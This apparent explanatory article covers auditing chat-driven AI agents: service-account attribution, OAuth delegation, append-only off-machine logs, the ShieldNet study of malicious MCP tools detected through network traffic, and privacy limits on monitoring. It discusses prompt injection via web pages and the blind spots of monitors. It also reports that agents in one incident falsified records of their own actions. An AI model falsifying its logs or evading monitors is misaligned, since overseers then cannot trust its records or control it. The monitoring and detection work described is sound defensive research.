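Other services keep logs too, but an agent that uses its owner's accounts appears in them as the owner. A file server would record that the manager opened payroll.xlsx, whether the manager or the agent did it.

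Claude Tag, Anthropic's agent for organisations' chat workspaces, is in public beta. According to Anthropic's *Review what Claude Tag has done*, the agent acts through its own service accounts, which appear in the audit log of each connected tool. The organisation can then see which actions were the agent's, and can suspend the agent's access without locking out an employee.

Several people may use the same agent, so a service account doesn't identify who made a request. Claude Tag therefore attributes each action it takes in a connected tool to the person who requested it. According to Anthropic, an activity page lists scheduled work, saved memory and network events. In the payroll example, an administrator could check that page for an unfamiliar scheduled task before it next ran.

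Some identity schemes name both the user and the agent in the credential itself. OAuth, a widely used system for giving programs limited access to accounts, has had an extension since 2020 that lets a token do this. A file server that supports the extension could record that the agent opened the file on the manager's behalf. The server can verify that a trusted service issued the token, so the agent can't simply invent a name.

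This would prove that the manager had delegated access to the agent, but not that the manager had asked for this particular file. An agent misled by a web page would still have a valid token. Similarly, Slack's signatures on the requests it sends to an app prove that a message came through Slack, but not that the account's owner typed it.

### Records out of an intruder's reach

OpenClaw keeps its ledger in a database on the agent's computer. An intruder who can run commands with the gateway's permissions may be able to change or delete that database, and the agent might do so itself. In the July incident at OpenAI, some agents falsified records of their own actions.

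The safest arrangement is to send each record to another machine as soon as the agent creates it. The agent's computer should be able to add records there but not change or delete them, and a different administrator should control the storage. If the agent reads the payroll file at 10:15:02 and the record leaves within a second, an intruder who takes over the computer at 10:16 can't remove it.

The intruder could still stop the export or send false records from then on. An unexpected gap should raise an alert, although gaps also occur when a laptop goes to sleep. False records can be checked against Slack's logs and the firewall's, which the agent doesn't write. In the example, if the intruder deleted trace T2, the firewall log would still contain an 840 KB upload with no matching job.

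Some ordinary settings can also lose evidence. OpenClaw can be set to export only a sample of its traces to save storage, so a company that exports half of them has about an even chance of missing the one it needs. A command for running a single isolated job deletes its temporary data by default, including the audit records.

MITRE recommends telemetry logging against attackers who plant instructions in an agent's memory, but reports no figures for how often it reveals them.

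### ShieldNet

An agent's log can also be incomplete because a tool did something it didn't report to the agent. *ShieldNet* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied tools with hidden malicious code. In one test, a user asked for the time in India. The tool gave the right answer but also sent dozens of requests to copy the configuration of a network device. The agent's record of the conversation would show only a question about the time.

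ShieldNet looks for such behaviour in the tool's network traffic. It works as follows:

1. A proxy on the computer decrypts web traffic, while a second program records every packet. ShieldNet blocks QUIC, a newer web protocol that could bypass the proxy.
2. The software turns the packets into a list of events, such as "looked up this name" or "connected to this address", and inserts the decrypted requests and responses in order of time.
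3. A small language model with 0.6 billion parameters reads the list and labels it as harmless or as one of the known types of attack.

The researchers built their test set from 109 real servers for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting tools to agents. These servers offered 984 tools. They inserted attacks based on 29 techniques from MITRE's catalogue into the tools' code, without changing the tools' descriptions or normal results. They recorded 19,961 combinations of server, tool and technique, including clean versions, and trained ShieldNet on about 6,000 separate samples.

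The table gives the results for whole tools. A method flagged a tool if it flagged any recording of that tool.

| Method | What it examined | False-alarm rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Tool inputs and outputs | 2.2% | 0.051 |
| GPT-5.2 | Tool inputs and outputs | 1.3% | 0.027 |
| Suricata, a conventional intrusion detector | Network traffic | 0% | 0.062 |
| GPT-5.2 | Network events | 26.7% | 0.838 |
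| Safe-NID, a machine-learning detector | Network traffic | 100% | 0.974 |
| ShieldNet | Network events | 2.2% | 0.998 |

On individual recordings, ShieldNet had an F1 of 0.995 and a false-alarm rate of 0.8%. It made interactions take about 21% longer. On three attack techniques missing from its training data, its F1 scores ranged from 0.949 to 0.982. The lowest score was for commands sent over ordinary web protocols, the technique of the three most similar to control through a chat service.

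The two GPT models that read tool inputs and outputs are among the few monitors of this kind with published error rates, and they missed nearly every attack. The researchers designed the test to make them fail by keeping the inputs and outputs free of any sign of the attacks. A planted instruction does appear in the text, so the test provides little evidence of how well such monitors would detect one.

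F1 is a poor guide to the false alarms in this test. Safe-NID wrongly flagged every harmless tool and still scored 0.974. If a detector flags everything, its recall is 1 and its precision equals p, the share of malicious cases, so:

F1 = 2p / (1 + p)

An F1 of 0.974 implies that about 95% of the test cases were malicious, whereas a company would hope that almost none of its recordings are. If 10 of 100,000 recordings were malicious, ShieldNet's 0.8% false-alarm rate would produce about 800 false alerts and at most 10 correct ones.

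The researchers may also have made their attacks easier to detect by adding a marker action to each malicious script, such as a ping to another computer, to show that the attack had run. One of the published traces contains pings, so ShieldNet may have learned to recognise the marker as well as the attack. It probably relied on more than the marker, because its results changed sharply when the researchers removed only the decrypted text.

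Without decryption, the false-alarm rate rose from 2.2% to 89.6% because the model often mistook an agent's ordinary encrypted traffic for data theft. The F1 score barely changed, at 0.977. A company that can't decrypt its agents' traffic therefore shouldn't expect the headline results.

Yuan and colleagues also ran ShieldNet on live traffic while Claude Code was connected to malicious tools, but they present this as a demonstration and give no error rates. ShieldNet doesn't detect actions that stay on the computer, such as deleting a file. More importantly for chat-driven agents, it is designed to detect malicious tools and doesn't identify unauthorized people giving the agent orders.

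### Reading messages or recording actions

ShieldNet examines network traffic, but it also exposes conversations. In the example about the time in India, the events given to the model included the user's full question and the assistant's answer, because the proxy had decrypted the agent's connection to its language model. With a chat-driven agent, the same connection could carry an employee's private messages and those of anyone who wrote to them. On WhatsApp, that might include a family group whose members have never dealt with the company.

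The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data-protection regulator, tells employers in its guidance on monitoring workers to have a specific purpose, choose the least intrusive method, and tell workers what they monitor and why. Employers must also assess the risks before any monitoring that is likely to seriously affect workers' rights. An employer that reads every message to an agent in case one is malicious would find it hard to show that no less intrusive method would work.

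Recording actions is less intrusive than recording the content of messages, and it is often enough for a first check. In the payroll example, the times, message identifiers, file name and destination showed the gap. Nobody had to read the manager's messages to see that a timer had started the upload.

OpenClaw's export lets the owner choose separately whether to include users' messages, the model's replies, tool inputs and tool results, and leaves all of these out by default. A company could include only tool inputs, which would normally show the file and the destination. This isn't completely private, since the input to an e-mail tool contains the e-mail, and even a file name such as "redundancies.docx" reveals something.

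Recording only actions makes some attacks harder to find. When a web page misleads an agent in the middle of a genuine request, the investigator needs to know what the person asked for. The company can leave the text in Slack and open a message only when an action linked to it looks wrong. In the version of the example where the upload belongs to trace T1, the investigator would need to read only message M1. On WhatsApp or Signal, the platform can't supply the text, so the investigator would need the owner's phone or the gateway's transcript, and probably the owner's help.
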